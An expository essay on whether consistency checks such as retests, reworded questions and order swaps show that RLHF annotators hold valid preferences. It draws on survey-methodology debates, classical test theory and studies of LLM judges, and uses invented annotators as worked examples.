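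For the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that one prompt should get the higher rating. For instance, they expected people to rate a request for a graphic account of cruelty to a cat as worse than a request for a milder one. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the ratings contradicted the expected order by more than 15 points, and they interpret these cases as non-attitudes. One researcher chose all the expected orders and decided which pairs were equivalent, and no one else checked these judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that someone who rates the prompts in the unexpected order might hold values the researcher doesn't understand.

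They also ran their own survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The rewording produced a statistically significant shift in one pair. About 13% of participants, which is only two people, gave ratings at least 15 points apart.

### Two inflated rates

Ghafouri and colleagues also give overall inconsistency rates for both datasets, but these are less informative than the analyses of individual items. They paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. For PluriHarms, they counted 240 of 673 pairs (36%) as inconsistent. But the 673 include the four pairs of prompts that they expected people to rate differently. By their own count, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected, in about 106 cases, or 44% of the pairs counted as inconsistent.

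For PRISM, they report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in their main results. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and 15-point rule, they report 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). The larger count must draw on a wider pool of pairs, and PRISM's design suggests that the pool includes different responses to the same prompt. Four responses to one opening prompt make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could contain up to 48,066 such pairs. If those are the pairs in the check, the 55% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to do.

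The smaller count has the same flaw. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses. In 70 of the other 71, the person had scored two different responses to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues state that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they rated, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. Inconsistency may well be routine, given the results of the real retests, but this figure doesn't show it.

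### An old argument about unstable answers

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In a 1964 essay, he examined a survey that had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers in one year did not predict their answers in another well. Converse concluded that large parts of the public, in a phrase quoted by Zaller and Feldman (1992), "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that political elites have fought over for years, and that these people answered because an interviewer had asked.

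Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency to the questions instead. In his model, each person has a real opinion, but the question and the answer options are vague, so the same opinion can lead to different answers on different days. He estimated this vagueness and found that it accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the earlier data.

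The same retest rate can come from annotators who have no preference or from annotators who have one but sometimes pick the wrong response. Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair of responses twice. If 50 of them have a firm preference and always repeat it, while the other 50 have none and choose at random, all of the first group and about half of the second will give matching answers, so the retest agreement is about 75%. Now suppose instead that all 100 have a real preference, but a vague question leads each of them to pick the wrong response 15% of the time. The chance that an annotator's two answers match is then 0.85² + 0.15², which is also about 75%.

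The two versions do differ in how scores vary between annotators. Over many repeated items, scores will bunch near 100% and near 50% if some people are steady throughout and others guess throughout, but near 75% if everybody makes occasional errors. Abercrombie and colleagues' 16 workers each repeated 200 items, and all had very similar consistency. This is evidence against a workforce split into people with opinions and people without them, but every worker could still have had opinions about most items and none about the rest.

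Later researchers tried to reduce the noise by combining several questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to multiple questions on the same broad topic and concluded that stable opinions are common. The reasoning is that random errors in individual answers partly cancel out. If one question has a retest correlation of $r$, and all the questions measure the same opinion equally well, the average of $k$ questions has a correlation of

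$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

When $r$ is 0.4, which looks like poor reliability, ten questions combined have a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. A company could combine answers in the same way by checking whether Ines, the annotator who wants information, tends to choose informative replies across 20 pairs, even if she wavers on some.

But averaging each person's answers doesn't show whether everyone has an opinion. If half of the people answer at random, their averages will fall near the middle of the scale, while the averages of people with real opinions will spread toward both ends. The people with opinions will make the correlation over the whole group high, and the others will barely lower it.

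Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) also object that some single questions produce very stable answers. For example, people rarely change their answer about which party they identify with. If survey questions were inherently noisy, that one should be noisy too, so answers on policy may be unstable because the opinions are. Defenders of Achen can reply that questions differ in quality. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. They found that reliability depended on features of the question, such as how many answers it offered.

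*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* reanalyzed panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a statistical method that separates people's opinions from errors caused by the way each question is asked. It found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, among both politically sophisticated and unsophisticated people. This supports Achen's side of the debate, which is still unsettled.

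The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 for a position in between, which corresponds to Ghafouri and colleagues' constructed preferences. In his view, a typical person holds several conflicting considerations about an issue and answers from whichever ones come to mind. Such a person isn't guessing, but also has no single true answer that a better question could recover. For example, an annotator might see a careful refusal as responsible on Monday and unhelpful on Thursday.

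All of this evidence concerns political opinions, and preference labels may be different because judging two replies on a screen is more concrete than saying what the government should do about housing. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the comparison with Converse's voters to hold mainly for contested or unfamiliar subjects.

### What a failed retest establishes

A single changed answer shows very little. In their formal model, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a person with a genuine preference will give the same answer under equivalent conditions with a probability close to 1, so any mismatch looks suspicious. But they accept elsewhere that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Such a person will give different answers in 37.5% of retests.

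A rate based on many repeats is more useful because it limits how well anyone could predict the labels. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that people choose the same reply both times in 68% of retests, as in the memory study. If all their preferences are equally firm, they choose their usual reply 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If some preferences are firm and the others are coin tosses, even a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time. The best possible accuracy lies between 68% and 80%. For the strong preferences alone, the range is 74% to 85%, and the reward model in that study reached 72.8%. Its remaining errors may come more from the labels than from the model, although ten people are too few to be sure.

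A low rate doesn't show that the annotator was careless. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. The boundaries were fairly consistent (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (kappa 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised the labeling scheme. Many of the changes weren't random, since the expert often began the same kind of segment one step earlier or later than before. One expert's reading of myths is weak evidence about chatbot annotators, but a careless annotator would be unlikely to have placed the boundaries so consistently.

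Two sessions also can't distinguish a change of mind from random variation, as Zaller and Feldman point out. A third session makes this possible. If people's opinions are really changing, their answers should differ more between the first and third sessions than between the first and second. If their answers merely fluctuate around a fixed opinion, the two differences should be about the same. Surveys with three and five rounds suggest that almost all instability in political answers is random. The image study would need at least one more round to support its explanation that its annotator had learned to be more critical.

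Repeated questioning can also help separate a weak preference from none. Suppose Ada favors response B three times in four, and the company asks her about the same pair five times, well apart. There is about a 90% chance that most of her answers will favor B. If she has no preference, the majority is equally likely to favor either response. This is too expensive for routine work, and she may start to remember the pair, but a company could do it for the few items that matter most.

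A cheaper option is to repeat the same items for every annotator. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about how a robot should act, repeats the same 20 scenarios for every participant to separate individual preferences from noise. If one annotator changes answers on many items that everyone else answers consistently, the likely cause is that person's attention or understanding of the task. If most annotators change their answers on the same item, the company should look at the item, which may be a close call, a badly worded question or something few people have a view on.

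## Why an annotator with a different interpretation passes a retest

Sam takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, so he chooses the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker both times and judges every other pair in the same way. Because his answers never change, the retest gives the company nothing to investigate. In their guide for practitioners, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that consistency is necessary for validity but not sufficient, because an annotator may steadily apply an idiosyncratic interpretation, meaning their own reading of the criterion that differs from the intended construct.

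### The argument

A consistency check compares an annotator's answers with the same annotator's other answers. Someone who interprets a word in the question differently from the designers can pass because his answers express a real preference, though about a quality the designers weren't asking about. His answers would match just as well if he had interpreted the word as they did.

In the first version of *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues wrote that consistency checks cannot detect a failure of measurement invariance. In the same passage of the published version, they write only that these checks cannot detect it on their own. The stronger claim still appears elsewhere in that version, including in the guide for practitioners. The weaker claim is easier to defend because one of their four checks can reveal a different interpretation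 if a company designs it for that purpose.

They are also inconsistent about how to classify Sam's labels. Their flowchart treats a label as a genuine preference, ready for training, if it passes a retest, a test of sensitivity to wording and a search for illogical answers. Sam's labels pass. But their table of answer types lists differing interpretations as measurement artifacts, which are remedied by fixing the question. The flowchart correctly shows that Sam has a preference, but it would mislead a company that wants to know whether his labels measure helpfulness as the designers define it.

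The difference affects what the chatbot learns. One of their examples is a health assistant that learns to tell patients what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A company could train such an assistant on labels from people like Sam without any of them failing a retest.

### Splitting a rating into three parts

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error in psychology, makes the argument exact. Psychologists usually apply it when they measure people with a test. In annotation, the company measures responses, and the annotator takes the place of the test as the measuring instrument.

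Suppose Sam rates several hundred responses for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating $X$ is the sum of three parts:

$$X = C + S + E.$$

$C$ is the part of Sam's rating that follows the intended construct, which for the health company is accuracy. $S$ is a stable influence the designers didn't intend, here how comforting the response is. $E$ is noise that changes each time Sam rates. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the variance of his ratings is the sum of their variances.

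When Sam rates the same responses again, $C$ and $S$ return unchanged and only $E$ is new. The correlation between his two sets of ratings is therefore

$$r_{\text{retest}} = \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

and the correlation between his ratings and the construct is

$$r_{\text{construct}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

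Suppose the variances of $C$, $S$ and $E$ are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Sam's retest correlation is (0.10 + 0.80) / 1.00 = 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. The correlation between his labels and $C$ is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32.

Sam can produce these figures without thinking about accuracy. Some comforting replies are also accurate, so a person who rates only by comfort will favor accurate replies some of the time. If comfort and accuracy have a correlation of one third across the responses, and comfort accounts for 0.90 of the variance in Sam's ratings, then the part associated with accuracy, $C$, is 0.90 × (1/3)², or 0.10. The remaining 0.80 is $S$. Comfort and accuracy can be correlated even though $C$ and $S$ are assumed not to be, because the overlap between comfort and accuracy counts as $C$.

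The figure of 0.32 therefore depends on which responses the company shows him. In a batch where the most soothing responses were also the least accurate, his ratings could be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with accuracy, while his retest correlation stayed at 0.90.

The retest correlation also doesn't depend on what the designers want. Suppose they decide, after all the ratings are in, that a helpful reply to an anxious person is a comforting one. All of the stable variance in Sam's ratings now counts as $C$, so his correlation with the construct rises from 0.32 to 0.95. His retest correlation stays at 0.90 because his ratings haven't changed.

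### A ceiling without a floor

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. In classical test theory, a true score is whatever stays the same when someone repeats the measurement, so Sam's true score is $C + S$. A textbook chapter from the Personality Project shows that the correlation between observed and true scores is the square root of the reliability. An annotator with a retest correlation of 0.90 can therefore have a correlation of at most √0.90, or about 0.95, with the construct, and only if $S$ is zero. Reliability sets no lower limit on validity, as these invented annotators show.

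| Annotator | $C$ | $S$ | $E$ | Retest correlation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, judging by accuracy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Someone who weighs accuracy and comfort | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Sam | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Sam, if comfort and accuracy were unrelated | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ines, distracted | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

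The last row qualifies the claim that consistency is necessary. When Ines is distracted, half of the variance in her ratings is noise and her retest correlation falls to 0.50, yet her ratings still track accuracy more than twice as well as Sam's. A company that kept the more consistent of the two would keep Sam. Low consistency limits how well an annotator can do, but an inconsistent annotator can still be more useful than a consistent one.

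More repetition would help Ines much more than Sam. If the company averages three of her distracted ratings for each response, the noise partly cancels and her correlation with accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Sam's ratings contain little noise and consistently reflect comfort much more than accuracy, so even an unlimited number of repeats would raise his correlation only from 0.32 to 0.33.

### An error that repeats itself

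Psychologists knew about this weakness of retests long before preference labels were collected. *Theory Testing and Measurement Error* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1999) describes three psychological processes that produce error in tests and questionnaires. Random response error comes from momentary lapses, such as misreading a word. Transient error comes from a mood or mental state that lasts for a whole session, such as sluggishness. Specific error comes from a person's idiosyncratic response to some feature of the measurement, such as interpreting a word in a questionnaire item differently from other people.

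Another example is a vocabulary test that includes the word "capon". Knowing that a capon is a kind of poultry may indicate a good vocabulary, but knowing that it is a castrated rooster may only indicate that the person grew up around farms. Someone with that background will get the item right today and again next month, so the advantage doesn't come from mood or luck.

A reliability coefficient can reveal a type of error only if that error lowers the coefficient. Whether an error lowers it depends on what changes between the two measurements.

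| Coefficient | What the researcher compares | Random response error | Transient error | Specific error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (the retest) | The same questions on two occasions | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Equivalence (including Cronbach's alpha) | Different questions on one occasion | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Equivalence and stability | Different questions on two occasions | Detects | Detects | Detects |

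In a retest, the annotator reads the same word again and interprets it in the same idiosyncratic way. This specific error repeats, which makes the two sets of answers more alike, so the researcher counts it as part of the true score.

Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003), in *Beyond Alpha*, examined these errors in measures of mental ability, personality and emotional traits. They mainly criticized Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use almost universally, for missing transient error. They found this error in all three areas, especially in emotional traits, so alpha overestimated reliability. A retest with the same questions catches transient error but misses error specific to those questions. The paper concluded that only the classical coefficient that changes both the questions and the occasion covers all three errors.

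That coefficient works for the capon problem because knowing about capons doesn't help with the next word. Sam's error is different because it comes from his interpretation of "helpful", a word the company uses for every pair. If he judged a fresh set of pairs on another day, he would still be looking for comfort.

Le, Schmidt and Putka (2009), in *The Multifaceted Nature of Measurement Artifacts*, examine this larger kind of error. It affects every question in a questionnaire, so it stays in the true score even when researchers change the questions and the occasion. To address it, they propose comparing two different questionnaires about the same construct, given on different days. For the health company, this would mean adding a second measure of accuracy that doesn't rely on the word "helpful".

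An error of this kind can be large. Le and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Green, Goldman and Salovey estimated the correlation between positive and negative emotion. The estimate was −0.34 when they measured each with a single questionnaire, which suggests that good and bad feelings are only loosely opposed, but −0.85 when they used several questionnaires for each. Each single questionnaire's own stable peculiarities had hidden most of the relationship.

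Le and colleagues' remedy requires two questionnaires that measure the same construct and differ only in incidental ways. Some researchers think of commitment to an employer as a single attitude and others as several, so a weak correlation between their questionnaires could reflect that disagreement instead of error. Similarly, in annotation, if the health company's designers disagreed about whether comfort is part of helpfulness, nobody could say how much of Sam's rating was error.

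### A check that measures effort

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose the retest as a way for companies to monitor annotators. They assume that an annotator considers each pair properly with probability $\eta$, the annotator's level of commitment, and otherwise picks a response at random. The company can't observe $\eta$, so it has to estimate it. This model leaves out annotators who consider each pair carefully but apply a different interpretation.

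The company gives the annotator a random sample of their items twice and uses the share of matching labels to judge whether their commitment meets a target, such as 95%, or is low enough for a penalty, such as 80%.

An annotator who guesses will match half the time. An annotator who considers the pair properly may still change the answer, and Liu and colleagues give this a probability of $\delta/2$. In other words, $\delta$ is how often a committed annotator ends up guessing anyway. The probability of a match is then

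$$P(\text{match}) = \eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + (1 - \eta)\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, an annotator who is always committed will match 95% of the time, one who is committed on 80% of items will match 86% of the time, and one who always guesses will match 50% of the time.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items. Let $p$ be the probability that a committed annotator prefers the first response, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. For a given pair, the two labels match with probability

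$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose both probabilities are 0.7, as for a pair where most people lean one way but many don't. Then $c$ is 0.16. A fully committed annotator will match the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses will match 50% of the time. That gap is 8 percentage points, compared with 45 when the company checks annotators against themselves. The number of items needed to tell two rates apart is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the expert check needs about 30 times as many.

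Liu and colleagues estimated the best that an expert check could do on four existing preference datasets. On three of them, where most pairs are close calls, an expert would have to review 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the error down to a reasonable level. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week and the company checks weekly, that means reviewing a few hundred of them. They note that a company with that budget could have the experts do the labeling, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

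The formula for matching oneself contains no $p$ or $p_e$. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since preference data has no true label and two careful people may legitimately choose different responses. Checking annotators against themselves also costs less than hiring experts and doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes. But $p$ is the only term that describes what the annotator prefers, so the formula can't be used to distinguish Sam from Ines. The expert formula includes this information through $c$, which is positive when the annotator and the expert lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. On pairs where the comforting reply is less accurate, Sam would agree less than half the time with an expert who judges accuracy, which is one reason to combine retests with expert audits.

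### The annotator who picks the longer response

If Ines, Sam and Ada are fully committed and $\delta$ is 0.1, each has an expected score of 0.95, or 19 matches out of 20. Suppose the company hires a fourth annotator, Leo, who always picks the longer response. His rule can't settle the nervous speaker pair, where both replies are 32 words long, but on most pairs one response is visibly longer, and he can label those without reading either. If he guesses on one pair in ten, his expected score is also 0.95. If he never slips, it is 1.00, the highest of the four, even though he does the least work.

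Sam and Leo pass the check for different reasons. Sam is committed, and his score correctly shows whether he is trying, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to know. It doesn't measure his interpretation. Leo isn't trying, yet the model estimates his commitment at 100% because it assumes that careless annotators guess at random. It therefore can't distinguish people who save effort by following a fixed rule from people with firm opinions.

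The score can also make committed annotators look as if they were guessing, because the company observes only the product $\eta(1 - \delta)$ and has to assume a value for $\delta$. Liu and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small for a committed annotator. But the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. Leaving ties aside, a company that assumed $\delta$ was 0.1 would calculate that they had guessed on 60% of the comparisons. If they were in fact fully committed, $\delta$ would have to be 0.64. The retest alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which matters more because Liu and colleagues go on to design contracts that tie pay to the score.

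Their claim that the check works equally well on easy and difficult pairs rests on the same assumption. They give $\delta$ a single value for all pairs, although people change their answers more often on close calls.

### What the other consistency checks can catch

The four checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differ in how well they expose a different interpretation.

A retest will catch a different interpretation if it changes between the two sessions. Suppose Ada reads "helpful" as actionable in March and as informative in April. If the two readings favor the same response on 80% of pairs, she will change her answer on the other 20%, in addition to any ordinary noise. The company will see that she is less consistent than her colleagues, but her record will look much like that of someone who guesses on 40% of the pairs. To find out that her interpretation changed, the company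 would have to notice that her changed answers all went from replies with practical steps to replies with explanations.

Swapping the order of the two responses won't expose Sam's or Leo's interpretation, because it doesn't change which response is comforting or which is longer.

An annotator with a different interpretation can pass even a retest that rewords the question, which looks like a more promising check because the problem lies in a word. Ghafouri and colleagues count "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. Sam may think that the most effective way to assist someone who is panicking is to calm them down, so he would choose the sympathetic reply under both wordings and pass. Ines might think that "helpful" calls for information and "assist effectively" calls for something the user can do. She would switch from response A to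 response B and fail, and the company would conclude that she had constructed her preference on the spot, even though she interprets each phrase consistently.

The wording check works only if the researcher's paraphrases mean the same thing to everyone, but a company needs the check most when people understand words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge parts of this problem, noting that definitions are abstract too and asking what "assists the user" means. They count "harmful" and "dangerous" as a valid pair but warn that the two words may trigger different associations. Sam might well change his answer if asked a much more specific question, such as which response explains the user's symptoms more accurately. But under Ghafouri and colleagues' rules, that question isn't a paraphrase, because it changes the criterion. Comparing Sam's two answers would then test his reading of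 "helpful" against the designers' definition, which is a test of validity.

**Related items.** This is the check that can expose Sam, but only if the company chooses the items with that in mind. Suppose it matches each response with another that is equally accurate but otherwise picked at random, so that one of them may be much more comforting. The two responses in a match share the same $C$ but not the same $S$ or $E$. The correlation between an annotator's ratings of matched responses is therefore

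$$r_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

For Ines at her best, the matched correlation is 0.90, the same as her retest correlation. When she is distracted, both are 0.50. For Sam, the retest correlation is 0.90 and the matched correlation is 0.10. Subtracting the matched correlation from the retest correlation gives $\sigma_S^2$ as a share of the total variance, which is zero for Ines in both conditions and 0.80 for Sam. The company can calculate this share without first guessing what the unintended influence is, but the result doesn't identify that influence. Leo would also show a large gap between the two correlations.

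Both checks are needed. If we had only the matched correlation, Sam would look like someone who had no view about helpfulness, but his high retest correlation rules that out.

The company has to match responses only on accuracy. If it paired responses that were alike in every respect, including tone, Sam's matched correlation would return to 0.90. Matching on accuracy requires someone who knows the designers' definition to judge how accurate each response is. The check works because it uses information about the construct from outside the annotator's labels. That is also why the published claim, that consistency checks alone can't find a different interpretation, is the better one.

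A consistency check that groups items by topic instead of by the intended construct can miss an annotator's different interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts rated for harm into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings by the variance expected in the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. The average ratio was below 1, meaning that ratings varied less within themes than they would by chance. They treat a low ratio as evidence of a valid preference. But an annotator who rated prompts by how alarming the vocabulary sounded would also get a low ratio, as long as prompts on the same theme used similar vocabulary.

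### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Companies also use language models as judges. It is easy to demonstrate the gap between consistency and validity with these models, because a researcher can repeat a question without worrying that the model will remember it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine people. A version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, gave three answers to each of 100 questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times, using the same written rubric.

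| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the average human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Much of the gap between LLaMA's scores and the human scores comes from LLaMA scoring higher overall, which wouldn't matter if a company only used it to rank answers. This doesn't affect the correlation, which is still only 0.275. The three scores for the same answer hardly varied, so $E$ is close to zero. If the average human score stands for the construct, then $C$ accounts for 0.275², or about 8%, of the variance in LLaMA's scores and about 12% in Qwen's. Nearly all the rest is $S$, the stable variance from something the people weren't responding to.

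The study doesn't establish what the unintended influence is. Tiwari tested whether the judges behaved like Leo, and they didn't. Their scores' correlation with answer length was 0.09 for LLaMA and −0.11 for Qwen, and adjusting for length barely changed their agreement with people. The gap also depended on the subject. LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics. The two judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either had with people, so they seem to share part of the unintended influence. Someone who compared only the two judges would overrate both.

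LLaMA was the more consistent judge and agreed less with people, but this difference is too uncertain to support a general rule. The 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations run from about 0.15 to 0.41 and from 0.18 to 0.49. The nine people also agreed unusually closely for open-ended answers, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them. GPT-2's answers may have been so plainly good or bad that people found them easy to score, which would make the judges' errors look worse than they would on harder answers.

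Larger comparisons also find that a judge can be consistent on a retest but inconsistent in other ways. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) includes results for 17 judges on two sets of paired responses, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Its measure of retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score on which 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items in MT-Bench and 36.7% of those in JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5% and 2.0% of the items. Repeating the question in the same order couldn't reveal the effect of position on Qwen's verdicts, because that effect was stable.

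Language models aren't always this consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several judges score the same material three times and found an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 on MT-Bench and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. On a set of summaries, the judges rated coherence consistently but fluency erratically. Consistency therefore depends on the model, the task and the criterion, so a company has to measure it each time before asking about validity.

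These results show that near-perfect consistency can coexist with poor agreement, which is all the logical argument requires. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens with people, whose answers are much less repeatable than those of a language model running the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues do not count human annotators like Sam. Their analyses of existing datasets start from conflicting answers, so they could not have found Sam, whose answers never conflict.

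## Comparing retest agreement with agreement between people

Suppose the health company shows the nervous speaker pair to 100 annotators, and they split evenly between response A and response B. Any two of them will agree about half the time, as they would if they were all guessing. The company can't tell from this whether its annotators have opposite preferences or none, but a retest can show which. If 50 annotators choose A nine times in ten and the other 50 choose B nine times in ten, each will repeat their answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% if all 100 are guessing.

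In general, let $p_a$ be the probability that annotator $a$ chooses response B. On any one pair,

$$\text{retest agreement} - \text{agreement between annotators} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_a),$$

where the variance is taken across annotators. It is 0.16 when the annotators have opposite preferences, giving a gap of 32 percentage points, and zero when they all guess. A retest alone can't distinguish Sam from Ines, but a retest combined with other people's labels shows how much annotators differ from one another in a lasting way.

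### Shared, individual and random variation

The same comparison works for ratings on a scale. Write each rating as

$$X = G + I + E.$$

$G$ is the part that all annotators share, such as the view that a garbled response is bad. $I$ is the annotator's own stable departure from $G$, and $E$ is noise that changes each time. The split between the intended construct, $C$, and the unintended influence, $S$, depended on what the designers wanted, but $G$ depends only on what the annotators have in common. The company can therefore estimate $G$ without defining helpfulness. If most annotators favor comforting replies, as Sam does, then much of Sam's $S$ belongs to $G$.

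Two annotators who rate the same responses have the same $G$ but a different $I$ and $E$. One annotator who rates them twice has the same $G$ and $I$ both times. If the three parts are uncorrelated and equally large for every annotator, then

$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad r_{\text{retest}} = \frac{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

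Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves $\sigma_I^2$ as a share of the total variance.

Suppose the shares are 0.30 for $G$, 0.45 for $I$ and 0.25 for $E$. The retest correlation is 0.75 and the correlation between annotators is 0.30. The gap of 0.45 is more than half of what is stable in a typical annotator's ratings, and it is peculiar to that person. Now suppose another company also finds a correlation of 0.30 between annotators, but a retest correlation of only 0.35. Its annotators disagree almost entirely because their ratings are noisy. That company might get better data from shorter shifts or more ratings per response, while the first company needs to find out what its annotators are judging by.

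A company that never repeats an item can't make this distinction. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a standard model in which each labeler gives one score per item, and the score depends on the item, the labeler's general generosity and random noise. Sam's liking for comforting replies would count as noise in this model, because nothing in the data would show that it recurs.

The gap also shows how much a developer could gain by tailoring a reward model to each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether annotators have stable preferences before personalizing. At the first company, a model that learned $G$ perfectly would correlate at √0.30, or 0.55, with one person's ratings, and a model that also learned each person's $I$ would reach √0.75, or 0.87. At the second company, personalization could raise the correlation only from 0.55 to 0.59.

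### What averaging five annotators does

Averaging ratings shrinks the parts that differ among them and leaves the shared part unchanged. If five annotators at the first company each rate a response once, the variance from $I$ falls from 0.45 to 0.09 and that from $E$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If one annotator rates it five times, only the variance from $E$ falls.

| Ratings averaged | Shared part | Stable individual part | Noise | Correlation with the shared part |
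|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, once | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| One annotator, five times | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Five annotators, once each | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The averages of two separate panels of five would correlate at 0.30 / 0.44, or 0.68, although any two individual annotators still correlate at only 0.30. A company that reports the panel figure makes its annotators look much more alike than they are. With enough people, even very weak agreement produces a steady average. Hönekopp (2006) calculates in *Once More*, a study of facial attractiveness, that if any two judges correlate at only 0.10, the averages of 80 judges will have a reliability of 0.90.

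Averaging labels across annotators reduces the effect of an unusual interpretation on the data, but it doesn't reveal that anyone has one. It also doesn't remove interpretations that several annotators share. If three of five annotators favor comforting replies, the average will too.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a similar split in their 2021 book *Noise*, which is about professionals whose judgments of the same case ought to match, such as judges passing sentence. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to cancer treatment, gives its main equation:

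$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

System noise is the total unwanted variation. Level noise comes from consistent differences between people, as when one oncologist always outlines a larger area for radiation than a colleague does. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases, as when two oncologists treat one type of tumor differently. Part of the pattern noise is stable and corresponds to $I$. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue and corresponds to $E$. Level noise has no counterpart in the split above because it doesn't affect a correlation.

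In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gave performance reviews as an example. He said research attributes only about a quarter of a rating to the employee's performance. The rest is level noise, occasion noise and each reviewer's idiosyncratic response to the employee.

Forensic scientists make the same comparison under other names. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* distinguishes repeatability (whether an examiner reaches the same conclusion twice) from reproducibility (whether different examiners reach the same conclusion). In 620 repeated comparisons by 65 examiners, 68% of the conclusions were the same both times and 1% were complete reversals. The study equates the lack of repeatability with occasion noise.

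AI researchers have looked for the same kinds of noise in labels, usually without having the same person label an item twice. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected new labels for two tests of AI common sense. They found that noise could change estimates of human performance by almost 10% and of ChatGPT's by more than 4%. But each annotator labeled a prompt at most once, so the audit couldn't separate the stable part of pattern noise from the occasion part.

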